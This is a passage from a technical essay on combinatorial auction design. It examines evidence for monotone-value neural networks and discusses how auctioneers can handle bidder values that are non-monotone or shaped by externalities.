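Assumptions other than monotonicity can also help. The Fourier method had a lower average loss than the plain network in LSVM and SRVM, although only the SRVM difference clearly exceeds the statistical uncertainty. It did worse than the plain network in MRVM. Its assumption that few patterns matter seems to fit some settings better than others.

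Weissteiner and colleagues didn't include support vector regression, which Brero and colleagues had used, because Weissteiner and Seuken had found in 2020 that plain networks did better. The lower loss that Brero and colleagues reported for a Canadian-style auction isn't directly comparable, because they allowed five times as many questions. The restriction to pairwise interactions in Brero and colleagues' method wouldn't be a handicap in GSVM, but could be in the other settings.

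The averages for MRVM also depend on which tuned network we compare. Weissteiner and colleagues tried three versions of each kind of network in the auctions, using the settings that had worked best for small, medium and large amounts of training data. They then reported the version with the lowest loss. For MRVM, the full results were:

| Answers used for tuning | MVNN | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
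| 10 | 8.16% | 10.96% |
| 100 | 8.67% | 10.19% |
| 300 | 9.96% | 9.05% |

The plain network did better when both had been tuned on 300 answers. But in LSVM and SRVM, even the worst MVNN had a lower average loss than the best plain network, so the conclusion there doesn't depend on which versions are compared.

Choosing the best of three versions on the same 50 auctions used for the final comparison makes both kinds of network look somewhat better than they would in new auctions. The significance tests don't account for this choice. For MRVM, where the versions overlap, selecting the networks on one set of auctions and comparing them on another would have been a fairer test.

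Another odd result is that the best MVNN for MRVM was the one tuned on only ten answers, when each bidder gave at least 40. One possible reason is that the search selected for accurate predictions on random bundles, while the auctioneer needs accurate predictions for the few bundles that might appear in an efficient allocation.

### Revenue and running time

In MRVM, auctions using the best plain network raised revenue equal to 39.7% of the highest achievable total value, compared with 34.5% for the best MVNN. In LSVM and SRVM, revenue was about five percentage points higher with the MVNN.

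Each VCG payment is the difference between two totals for the other bidders. With MVNNs, both totals were higher in MRVM, but the second rose by more:

| Average per bidder, as a share of the highest total value | MVNN | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Others' best total without the bidder | 86.1% | 85.9% |
| Others' total in the chosen allocation | 82.7% | 81.9% |
| Payment | 3.4% | 4.0% |

With ten bidders, these payments add up to about 34% and 40%.

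Weissteiner and colleagues suggest that the MVNN's disadvantage comes from how the auctioneer divides up the questions. In each round, a bidder answers one question from the predicted-best allocation for everyone and three from allocations that each leave out a randomly chosen bidder. With ten bidders, the auctioneer therefore improves the allocation for everyone more often than any particular allocation that leaves someone out. They think the MVNN's questions are highly specialised and mostly improve the allocation they came from, while the plain network's questions are more random and improve the different allocations more equally. If this is right, asking each bidder as many questions per round as there are bidders should remove the MVNN's disadvantage.

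Asking random questions raised even more revenue in MRVM (43.6%) but lost almost half of the achievable value, so high revenue is not evidence of a good model.

Later results weaken this explanation. *Bayesian Optimization-based Combinatorial Assignment*, the paper that introduced BOCA, includes a test in which the auctioneer again used only an MVNN's predictions and asked four questions per round, but with better starting weights and new tuning. The most efficient version raised 40.2% in MRVM, slightly more than the plain network had, and the other three versions raised between 40.3% and 41.9%. Making the model monotone therefore did not have to result in low revenue, even with the original division of questions.

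We should be more cautious about revenue in the other settings, because the simulation stopped as soon as the auctioneer had found an efficient allocation. A real auctioneer wouldn't know this and would keep asking questions. These questions can't raise the value that the other bidders get in an efficient allocation, but they can reveal better allocations that leave out one bidder, which increases that bidder's payment. Stopping early therefore tends to understate revenue, especially for a model that finds the efficient allocation quickly.

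Weissteiner and colleagues compared the running times of MVNNs and unconstrained networks of equal size in ten LSVM auctions, with a limit of 200 seconds for each winner determination problem. The MVNN's integer program had twice as many binary variables, yet the solver finished it sooner, and the time difference grew with the size of the network. They suggest that this is because monotone functions are more regular, or because the solver can exploit the restrictions on the weights.

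Auctions with MVNNs didn't necessarily finish sooner, because the search often selected larger MVNNs. With the most efficient version of each network, an SRVM auction took about 20 hours with MVNNs and 40 minutes with plain networks. The MVNN auctions also took longer in MRVM (2.6 hours against 1.8) and slightly longer in LSVM. These times reflect the size of the networks as well as the constraints. Spectrum auctions can last for weeks, so a few extra hours of computing would matter little.

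### Which difference caused the improvement

The simulated bidders always report truthfully, and their values are monotone and normalised, so the MVNN's constraints exclude only functions that no simulated bidder could have. The experiments therefore measure how much a correct assumption helps, but not how much a wrong one would hurt. No simulated bidder dislikes any item, so a plain network gains nothing from being able to represent dislikes.

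The two kinds of network also differ in their weights, biases and activation, and Weissteiner and colleagues scaled the reported values differently for each. Any of these differences might account for part of the improvement. For example, the cap on the activation makes it easy for a single neuron to represent substitutes, whether or not the weights are restricted.

The experiments show even less about normalisation. In the auctions, Weissteiner and colleagues added the empty bundle, with a value of zero, to the plain network's training data. The plain network could therefore learn that winning nothing is worth zero, although it didn't have to fit that value exactly. This makes the comparison fairer, since the auctioneer knows the value without asking. But because both networks had this information, the experiment compares two ways of using it.

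A test with four kinds of network could separate the two assumptions:

| | Value of the empty bundle fixed at zero | Value of the empty bundle learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Monotone** | MVNN | MVNN with a trainable constant and unrestricted biases |
| **Not monotone** | Unrestricted weights, minus the prediction for the empty bundle | Unrestricted weights |

All four networks should use the capped activation and the same scaling, and all should receive the empty bundle's value as data. Comparing the rows would then measure the effect of monotonicity, and comparing the columns would measure the effect of fixing the empty bundle's value exactly. Adding a plain network would show how much the cap contributes. Weissteiner and colleagues report no results for the monotone network with a learned constant or for the soft-MVNN.

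Tuning may matter almost as much as the constraints. With new starting weights and tuning, the MVNN in the BOCA paper had a loss of 7.51% in MRVM, down from 8.16%. That improvement of 0.65 percentage points is close to the 0.89-point gap between the original MVNN and the plain network. The new test also used a more precise solver, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Still, a plain network with similar improvements to its starting weights and tuning might have closed part of the gap.

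All of the evidence also comes from closely connected sources, since Seuken co-authored the test suite, the original comparison and the work on the later auctions discussed below. The researchers have published their code, so others can check the results, but repeating the experiments on a different simulator would be a stronger test. The large improvements in LSVM and SRVM are good evidence that the MVNN as a whole works better than a plain network for bidders like these. There is weaker evidence that monotonicity itself causes the improvement, and almost none that normalisation does.

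### Later auctions hold the constraints fixed

BOCA's predictions and its optimistic estimates both come from MVNNs, so the experiments hold monotonicity and normalisation fixed. The paper does separate the effect of the optimistic estimates from that of the new starting weights and tuning:

| Average efficiency loss | LSVM | SRVM | MRVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MVNN | 0.70% | 0.23% | 8.16% |
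| Retuned MVNN | 0.53% | 0.21% | 7.51% |
| BOCA | 0.39% | 0.06% | 7.77% |

Compared with the retuned MVNN, BOCA was significantly better only in SRVM. In MRVM its average loss was slightly higher. The paper suggests that 100 questions are too few to explore such a large setting, where an allocation involves 980 decisions about whether a bidder gets an item. Starting with 20 random questions instead of 40 didn't change the results significantly. The optimistic estimates also took longer to compute. A simulated MRVM auction took 28 hours with BOCA and about five with the retuned MVNN.

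BOCA's upper limit on the optimistic estimates also depends on monotonicity, so a version with plain networks would need another way to cap them.

Soumalias and colleagues use MVNNs to choose prices in their learning-based clock auction. They compare this auction with the ordinary clock auction, which has no model of the bidders. The next table shows efficiency after 100 rounds, averaged over 100 simulated auctions. "Accepted prices" means the auctioneer uses only the bidders' choices, while "stated values" means bidders also state their true value for every bundle they chose.

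| | GSVM | LSVM | SRVM | MRVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-based, accepted prices | 98.2% | 91.6% | 99.6% | 93.0% |
| Ordinary, accepted prices | 90.4% | 82.6% | 99.6% | 92.4% |
| Learning-based, stated values | 98.9% | 96.4% | 99.9% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, stated values | 93.6% | 91.6% | 99.8% | 92.6% |

The learned models improved efficiency by eight or nine percentage points in the two smallest settings when the auctioneer used only accepted prices. This compares a monotone model with no model, so it doesn't show whether a plain network would have done as well. Testing this would be fairly simple, since the same training method works for plain networks. Choosing the next prices took less than 45 minutes per round on average, and less than ten in three of the four settings. This should be fast enough for spectrum auctions, which rarely have more than two rounds a day.

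The hybrid auction of Soumalias and colleagues (2025) has the lowest losses of these designs. It makes 40 demand queries followed by 60 value queries, and also uses MVNNs throughout. The table compares the auctions' average efficiency losses.

| Auction | Questions per bidder | GSVM | LSVM | SRVM | MRVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clock auction | 100 demand | 9.60% | 17.44% | 0.37% | 7.53% |
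| Learning-based clock auction | 100 demand | 1.77% | 8.36% | 0.41% | 6.94% |
| BOCA | 100 value | not tested | 0.39% | 0.06% | 7.77% |
| Hybrid auction | 40 demand, 60 value | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 4.81% |

In MRVM, the hybrid auction's loss was about three percentage points lower than BOCA's, a gap more than three times as large as that between the original MVNN and the plain network. So the kind of question bidders answer seems to matter more in this setting than whether the model is monotone. The ordinary clock auction uses no learned model, yet its average loss in MRVM was also slightly lower than BOCA's.

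The order of the queries also matters. Soumalias and colleagues found that asking value queries before demand queries increased the loss by up to five percentage points. Early value queries mostly concern random bundles, which are unlikely to win. When demand queries came first, the hybrid auction needed at most 74 queries per bidder to do significantly better than BOCA or the learning-based clock auction did after 100.

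The experiments with language models concern university courses rather than auctions. Soumalias and colleagues had a language model compare about 300 pairs of schedules on behalf of each simulated student, then trained the MVNNs on its answers. A language model also wrote the descriptions of the students' preferences from numerical values.

On average, the final schedule was worth 19.3% more to the student than the one based only on their initial report. In 74% of cases, the student preferred the new schedule. Soumalias and colleagues then changed other parts of the method, while still using monotone and normalised networks:

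- The improvement fell to 3.3% when the language model answered without reasoning step by step.
- It fell to 8.3% when they trained the network with a standard loss that makes no allowance for wrong answers. The language model gave the wrong answer more than a quarter of the time.
- It fell to about 10% or 11% with other ways of choosing which schedules to compare, including at random.

Neither assumption has an obvious role in this experiment. Every course had unlimited places, so each student could take any five courses and received the combination with the highest predicted value. The value of an empty schedule therefore doesn't matter, and monotonicity doesn't determine which of two schedules of equal size is worth more. Monotonicity could still help indirectly by preventing the network from learning that adding a course lowers a schedule's value, but only if students don't dislike any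 courses.

The 2026 pricing policy of Paul Tosta and colleagues has no separate bidder models to constrain, but its training data still follows the assumptions. All the simulated bidders are single-minded, so the policy is never trained on a bidder who would pay to avoid an item.

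## When bidders' own values are not monotone or not anchored at zero

Unlike the simulated bidders, a real bidder may have true values that break the assumptions, or may have values that satisfy them but report those values inaccurately. The auctioneer sees only the reports. If a phone company reports a value of 5 for licence A and 3 for licences A and B together, adding B might really reduce the value to the company by 2, or the company might have misjudged one of the bundles.

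### Items that a bidder would pay to avoid

A regulator may require the winner of a licence to build a network in a sparsely populated area. Suppose licence B would earn the company 2 but require it to spend 4 on masts. Adding B to a bundle then lowers its value by 2, so the report of 3 for A and B together is correct.

Whether such an obligation breaks monotonicity depends on the penalty for ignoring it. If the regulator only takes back an unused licence, the company can discard B at no cost, so its values stay monotone. If the regulator also charges a fine of 0.5, adding B lowers a bundle's value by at most 0.5, as with the piano that has a removal cost. The company loses the full 2 only if the regulator can force it to build.

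The same licence can lower the value of one bundle and raise the value of another. If the masts for A already cover most of B's area, B's building cost might fall from 4 to 1. B would then add 1 to the value of A, although B alone is still worth −2.

Some auctions allocate tasks that nobody wants, such as weekend shifts. Suppose a nurse would need to be paid 3 to work on Saturday, 4 to work on Sunday and 9 to work on both days. Her values for the four bundles are 0, −3, −4 and −9, so they fall as the bundle grows. We can make them monotone by listing the shifts she avoids instead of the ones she works. Compared with working both days, avoiding Saturday is worth 5 to her, avoiding Sunday 6, and avoiding both 9. A monotone network can learn these values without modification. If bidders want some items and dislike others, the designer can do this for the disliked items alone, but the method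 fails for a licence like B, which raises the value of some bundles and lowers the value of others.

In an exchange, participants arrive with items of their own, so one can end up with zero utility and still be worse off than before. Suppose a television station owns a licence that is worth 8 to it and 10 to a phone company. The station's values for its final holdings are monotone and normalised, since they are 8 with the licence and 0 without it. But a guarantee that its utility won't fall below zero doesn't protect it, because it could lose the licence and receive no payment. The auctioneer has to measure value relative to what the station started with, which makes giving up the licence worth −8.

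VCG also leaves the auctioneer with a loss of 2 here. The phone company pays 8, the value that the station gives up, and the station receives 10, because without it there would be no licence for the phone company to buy. The earlier proof that payments are never negative does not apply, because it assumes that a bidder's items remain in the auction when the bidder leaves, and the station would take its licence with it.

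### Losing to a rival

Normalisation also fails if a bidder who wins nothing cares who wins instead. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, worked out how to sell a single item to such bidders. Their opening case is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared other countries would get them, so they in effect paid to stop a sale. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons. In 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling them, and Russia is thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukraine's debts.

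Suppose two phone companies want one licence. Compared with nobody getting it, the licence is worth $20 million to whichever company wins it, and the other company loses $30 million. A sale therefore lowers the total value by $10 million, so it is efficient to leave the licence unsold.

An ordinary auction doesn't produce this outcome. Each company would pay up to $50 million to win rather than let its rival win, so the price rises to about $50 million. The winner gains $20 million and pays $50 million, while the loser pays nothing and loses $30 million. Both end up $30 million worse off than if there had been no auction.

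In the auction that Jehiel and colleagues designed, the seller can earn even more by not selling. The seller asks each company for slightly less than $30 million to keep the licence off the market. If one company refuses to take part, the seller sells to the other. Each company would rather pay than let the other get the licence, so the seller collects almost $60 million and keeps the licence.

In general, let πᵢ be the item's value to buyer i compared with no sale, and let αᵢⱼ be the harm to buyer j if i wins. If the seller knows all these numbers, its highest possible revenue is

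Σᵢ maxⱼ αⱼᵢ + max(0, maxᵢ(πᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ))

The first part charges every buyer for the outcome it fears most. The second adds something only if one buyer's value exceeds the total harm to the others. If the licence were worth $45 million to the first company, the seller would sell it to that company for about $75 million, with $45 million for the licence and $30 million for keeping it from the rival. The rival would pay nothing, because the outcome it feared most would have happened.

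This depends on the buyers believing a threat and not paying one another to stay out. With full information, the result is always efficient. If only the buyer knows how much harm it would cause, the seller may sell even when the sale is inefficient. Suppose a buyer has the highest possible value, 20, and would harm its only rival by 30, but the average harm is 10. The seller goes by the average and sells. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) found in *Strategic nonparticipation* that some buyers do best by staying away from the market, even though this doesn't protect them from the harm.

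No check on a bidder's reports about its own bundles can detect this problem. Each phone company could report values of 50 for the licence and 0 for winning nothing, which are monotone and normalised. The learned models would fit these reports perfectly, and the auctioneer would record a total value of 50 for a sale whose true total is −10.

### Larger bundles that draw lower bids

People also report lower values for larger bundles when they have no reason to dislike the extra items. List (2002), in *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, sold baseball cards at a sports-card market. One set had ten cards that a professional grading company had rated as mint or near mint. The other had the same ten cards plus three rated as poor. Participants bid with their own money, under rules that made truthful bidding their best strategy. Some saw and bid on only one set, while others saw and bid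 on both.

Adamowicz, Alevy and List report the average bids in *Using experimental methods in environmental and resource economics*, along with those from a 2003 follow-up with ungraded cards. The table shows the bids of people who weren't professional dealers.

| | Seen alone: 10 cards | Seen alone: 13 cards | Seen together: 10 cards | Seen together: 13 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded cards (List) | $4.86 | $3.06 | $3.72 | $4.52 |
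| Ungraded cards (follow-up) | $4.05 | $1.82 | $2.89 | $3.32 |

Each average comes from 30 to 37 people. In List's experiment, people who saw only one set bid an average of $1.80 more for the ten-card set than for the larger set, a gap about twice its standard error. In the follow-up, the gap was $2.23, more than four standard errors. When people saw both sets, they bid more for the larger one. When asked to choose a set instead of bidding, 23 of 25 non-dealers in List's experiment took the thirteen cards.

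Professional dealers showed much less of this effect. When they saw only one set, they bid an average of $3.20 for ten cards and $2.70 for thirteen in one experiment, and $3.52 and $3.36 in the other. These differences could be due to chance. All 28 dealers who had to choose between the two sets took the larger one.

List took the idea from an experiment by the psychologist Hsee. In *Less Is Better* (1998), Hsee asked 104 students what they would pay for dinnerware in a clearance sale. Students who saw only a set of 24 intact pieces offered $32.69 on average. Those who saw only a 40-piece set, made up of the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones, offered $23.25. Students who saw both sets offered $29.70 for the smaller and $32.03 for the larger. Hsee's explanation is that people can't easily judge whether 31 good pieces is a lot, but they can see at once that some pieces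 are broken.

The nuisance of throwing away broken plates can't explain this result. It would also have lowered the offers of students who saw both sets, but they offered more for the larger set.

Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated Hsee's work in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*. According to a 2025 summary for the SIPS conference, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, the replication had 403 participants. The gap between the dinnerware sets when seen alone was 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.97 in the original. There was weaker support for the finding that people prefer the larger option when they see both.

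Adamowicz and colleagues also describe a survey about preserving farmland in which the effect didn't appear. Of the people asked for $50 to preserve 500 acres permanently, 58% agreed. Of those offered the same 500 acres plus another 50 for five years, 51% agreed, but the difference wasn't significant.

In all these experiments, when people saw only one set, different people valued the small and large sets, so nobody contradicted themselves, as Hsee notes of his own results. The results are still a warning for value-query auctions, where the auctioneer asks about one bundle at a time. Spectrum bidders are probably more like the dealers than like casual collectors, although a package of 40 licences is much harder to judge than thirteen baseball cards. The gap was larger for the ungraded cards, but the difference between the two gaps is well within sampling error, so it is only weak evidence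 that uncertainty strengthens the effect.

Bids from real spectrum auctions don't easily show how common such mistakes are. If a company has bid 5 for A and the seller may keep B, its bid of 3 for A and B together can never win, because selling A alone brings in more. A company with a limited number of bids therefore has little reason to submit it. Finding few such bids would be weak evidence that companies' values are monotone. If one did appear, it could reflect an obligation, a mistake or an attempt to avoid winning B.

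Language models that answer for bidders could make the same mistake. The language model's errors in the course-allocation experiment don't show whether they do, because monotonicity doesn't determine which of two schedules of the same size is worth more. A direct test could copy List's design by asking a model to value a bundle in one conversation and a larger bundle in another, then asking it to value both in the same conversation.

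### What a monotone model does with the reports

Suppose the auctioneer trains a monotone model on the company's reports of 5 for A and 3 for A and B together (AB). The model must predict at least as much for AB as for A, so its two errors add up to at least 2, and at least one of them is 1 or more. A model fitted by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors, predicts 4 for both bundles.

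More answers can make this error worse. If the company also reports 3 for three other bundles that contain both licences, the best monotone fit gives all five bundles the average of their reported values, 3.4. The prediction for A is then 1.6 too low, even though the company reported A's exact value.

These errors change what the auctioneer asks about next. Suppose there is a third licence, C, worth 3.5 to the company, which needs only one of A and C. A rival also needs only one of them and values A at 4 and C at 3. Neither wants B, and the seller may keep it. The best allocation gives A to the company and C to the rival, for a total of 5 + 3 = 8. If the models' other predictions are correct, the predicted total is 4 + 3 = 7 for this allocation and 3.5 + 4 = 7.5 for the reverse. The auctioneer therefore asks the company about C and the rival about A.

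The auctioneer will probably find the better allocation if there is time for another round. Otherwise, the auctioneer has to accept an allocation worth 7.5, an efficiency loss of about 6%, because the rival has never reported a value for C. This happens whether B really costs the company 2 or the company can discard B and misreported the value of AB, since the model underestimates A in both cases.

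The final award is based on the reports, so it doesn't use the wrong prediction for A. The report of 3 for AB does no harm at this stage either, because the seller can award A alone for 5.

If the seller must allocate every licence, the auctioneer also has to find out who suffers least from B. Suppose B would cost the company 2 and the rival 3. Giving AB to the company and C to the rival is worth 3 + 3 = 6, while giving A to the company and BC to the rival is worth 5 + 0 = 5. A monotone model can't represent either cost. If both models predict that B adds nothing, the two allocations tie, and choosing the wrong one loses 17% of the achievable value. The auctioneer can discover the costs by asking, but a monotone model can't use one answer to predict that B will lower the value of other bundles, as a plain network could.

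This misfit comes from stated values. Truthful answers to demand queries at non-negative prices don't cause it.

### Repairing the reports or loosening the model

The table shows how several remedies handle the reports of 5 and 3.

| Response | Prediction for A | Prediction for AB | Extra questions | Effect on winner determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the monotone model | 4 | 4 | None | None |
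| Take the monotone closure of the reports | 5 | 5 | None | None |
| Ask again | New answer | New answer | At least one per conflict | None |
| Penalise negative weights (strength 1) | 4.5 | 3.5 | None | Looser bounds |
| Leave B unconstrained | 5 | 3 | None | Slightly more work to find bounds |
| Allow each item to do harm of up to 2 | 5 | 3 | None | One extra term per item |
| Learn the empty bundle's value | 4 | 4 | None | None |

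The simulations described earlier can't show which of these works best.

**Taking the closure** raises the report for AB to 5, the value of the best bundle inside it. With 100 answers, the auctioneer compares only 4,950 pairs. The result is correct if the company can discard B and reported A accurately. If the company can't discard B but the seller can keep it, the closure is safe as long as the auctioneer awards A alone. If every licence must go to someone, the closure overstates the company's value for AB by 2. It also weakens the guarantee that bidders never pay more than they reported, because the auctioneer could now charge up to 5 for a bundle that the company valued at 3.

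Taking the highest report also turns random mistakes into overestimates. Suppose a bidder values four nested bundles at 5 each and independently reports each one as 4 or 6 with equal probability. The closure for the largest bundle is 6 unless all four reports are too low, so it averages 5.875.

List's baseball card data suggest that this matters. The closure of the average bids from people who saw one set is $4.86 for both sets, and the least-squares fit is $3.96. People who saw both sets bid $3.72 for one and $4.52 for the other. If these bids are the better guide, the closure is too high by $1.14 and $0.34, while the least-squares fit is too high by $0.24 for the first set and too low by $0.56 for the second. A monotone model's compromise can therefore be better than the closure when the conflict comes from a misjudgement.

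Asking again is the only remedy that can distinguish a mistake from a real cost. The auctioneer could show the company both bundles and both answers. If the company still says 3, the auctioneer should stop treating B as harmless. The card and dinnerware experiments support showing the bundles together, but they compared different groups of people and didn't ask anyone to revise an earlier answer. A bidder might also change a correct answer because the question implies that it was wrong.

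Each conflict uses at least one question, and finding the conflicts can take far more. With 98 items, random bundles almost never contain one another, so the auctioneer may have no pairs to compare. Testing each item once, by comparing the full set with the 98 sets that each lack one item, takes 99 questions, nearly all the questions allowed in the experiments.

**A soft constraint** gives a compromise that depends on the strength of the penalty. Take the simplest case, a linear model with one weight for A and one for B. If training minimises the sum of the squared errors plus λ times the size of B's negative weight, the predictions are

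M(A) = 5 − λ/2 and M(AB) = 3 + λ/2

for λ between 0 and 2. With no penalty, the model fits both reports. At 2 or above, it predicts 4 for both, as if the constraint were strict. The right strength depends on how often bidders make mistakes and how often items really do harm, which the auctioneer usually doesn't know. Weissteiner and colleagues proposed this remedy but didn't report any tests of it.

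**Leaving B unconstrained** makes sense if the designer knows which licences carry obligations. In an MVNN, we can allow the first layer's weights on B to be negative and keep every other restriction. The model stays monotone in all the other items and still gives the empty bundle a value of zero. For example, if φ is the capped activation with a cap of 1, then 5φ(x_A − 0.4x_B) equals 5 for A and 3 for AB. It equals 0 for B alone, because the neurons' outputs and the output weights can't be negative. To give B alone a value of −2, the network also needs a direct connection from B to the output with a negative weight.

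Winner determination becomes only slightly harder. Each neuron still reaches its highest and lowest sums when the other items are all present or all absent, so the auctioneer only has to try these two cases with and without B, which takes four runs of the network instead of two. With ten unconstrained items it takes 2,048 runs, which is still quick for a small network.

Removing the constraint from every item would risk losing the MVNN's advantage over plain networks when bidders' values really are monotone.

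**Allowing limited harm** suits a market in which every item has a known maximum disposal cost c. For every item in a bundle, the auctioneer adds c to the reported value, trains an ordinary MVNN on the adjusted reports and subtracts the same amounts from its predictions. With c = 2, the reports of 5 for one item and 3 for two items both become 7, which a monotone model can fit, and the subtraction restores the original values. The empty bundle stays at zero, and the simple method for finding bounds still works because the trained network is monotone. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams do the reverse, adding an amount per item to make a network monotone. If c is too high, the constraint rules out very little and the model loses most of the benefit of monotonicity.

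**Learning the empty bundle's value** can help when a company reports its total earnings, though it doesn't resolve a conflict between A and AB. The company's reports for other bundles may not determine that value. If it reports 58 for A and 65 for AB, a monotone model can give the empty bundle any value up to 58. The auctioneer can find the value with one question, by asking what the company would earn if it won nothing. If the answer is 50, the auctioneer must then subtract 50 from both the reports and the model's predictions.

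### Values for whole allocations

None of these remedies helps when a company cares what its rivals win, because the models take only the company's own bundle as input. *Combinatorial Auctions with Externalities* (Krysta, Michalak and colleagues, 2010) lets bidders value whole allocations. A bid is a list of rules, each with a condition and an amount, and an allocation is worth the sum of the amounts whose conditions it meets. The amounts can't be negative, so a bidder expresses harm by putting a positive amount on allocations that avoid it.

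Each phone company in the earlier example would need two rules: "20 if I win the licence" and "30 if my rival doesn't". If the licence stays unsold, each company's second rule applies, for a total of 60. If either company wins, it gets 50 and the other gets 0, so the auctioneer can now see that not selling is better by 10.

The language can represent every value function with no negative values, but some need exponentially many rules. Conditions can use only "and" and "or", yet checking whether even one can be met is NP-complete. This is because each item can go to only one bidder, so "company 1 gets A and company 2 gets A" can never be true. Krysta and colleagues propose an integer program and approximation methods for choosing the winners.

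Bidders also have much more to report when they care about what others win. In *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1999) study the sale of a single item and give each buyer a separate payoff for every possible winner and for no sale, which makes eleven payoffs per buyer when there are ten buyers. With two bidders and ten items, a bidder who cares about the whole allocation has to consider 59,049 allocations instead of 1,024 bundles.

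A simpler version assigns an amount to each pairing of an item with a possible winner, so with 98 items and ten bidders, each bidder would report 980 numbers. This version can't represent substitutes or complements.

A learned model could take the whole allocation as its input and be constrained so that giving a bidder more items never lowers its value and, in markets where rivals' gains only do harm, giving rivals more items never raises it. For an auction of Canada's size, each model would need 980 inputs instead of 98. The auctioneer would also have to tell bidders what their rivals might win before asking for a value. This would remove the secrecy that Brero and colleagues rely on to discourage manipulation.

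### A procurement auction for non-monotone values

*Repeated Descent* (Charalampopoulos, Fotakis and Tolias, 2026) presents an auction with a proven guarantee for non-monotone values, though in a different kind of market, where an employer with a fixed budget hires workers. The workers arrive in random order, and each accepts or rejects a single offer. The employer's value function is public and normalised. It is also submodular, so a worker never adds more to a larger team than to a smaller team within it. In the non-monotone case, an extra worker can lower the team's value.

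The employer offers each worker a payment proportional to what that worker would add to the team. It starts at a low rate and doubles it repeatedly until the hired workers provide enough value, then returns to the lowest rate. When values are monotone, the auction guarantees at least 1/1,046 of the best achievable value on average.

Early hires can make later workers less useful, and the proof has to limit this loss. Monotonicity limits it to an amount related to the value the employer has already collected. Without monotonicity, that step fails, so the auction also uses random selection. For any non-negative submodular function, keeping each member of a group with probability one half gives, on average, at least a quarter of the value of the best team within the group.

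Suppose worker A is worth 5 alone, worker B is worth 0 alone and the two together are worth 3. Random selection gives teams worth 0, 5, 0 and 3 with equal probability, for an average of 2. The best team is worth 5, so the guarantee is 1.25. The value of the best team within a group is the monotone closure of the employer's value function, so the proof can use monotonicity again even though the original function isn't monotone.

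When the employer must decide on each worker immediately, the guarantee for non-monotone values is 1/181,000 of the best achievable value, about 173 times weaker than for monotone values. These guarantees come from worst-case proofs, so they don't predict the loss in a typical auction. When the employer can wait before deciding, the best known randomised auctions guarantee 1/4.3 of the best value for monotone submodular functions and 1/12 for non-monotone ones. In all these auctions the employer already knows its value function, while a combinatorial auctioneer would first have to learn from the bidders which items lower the value of a bundle.
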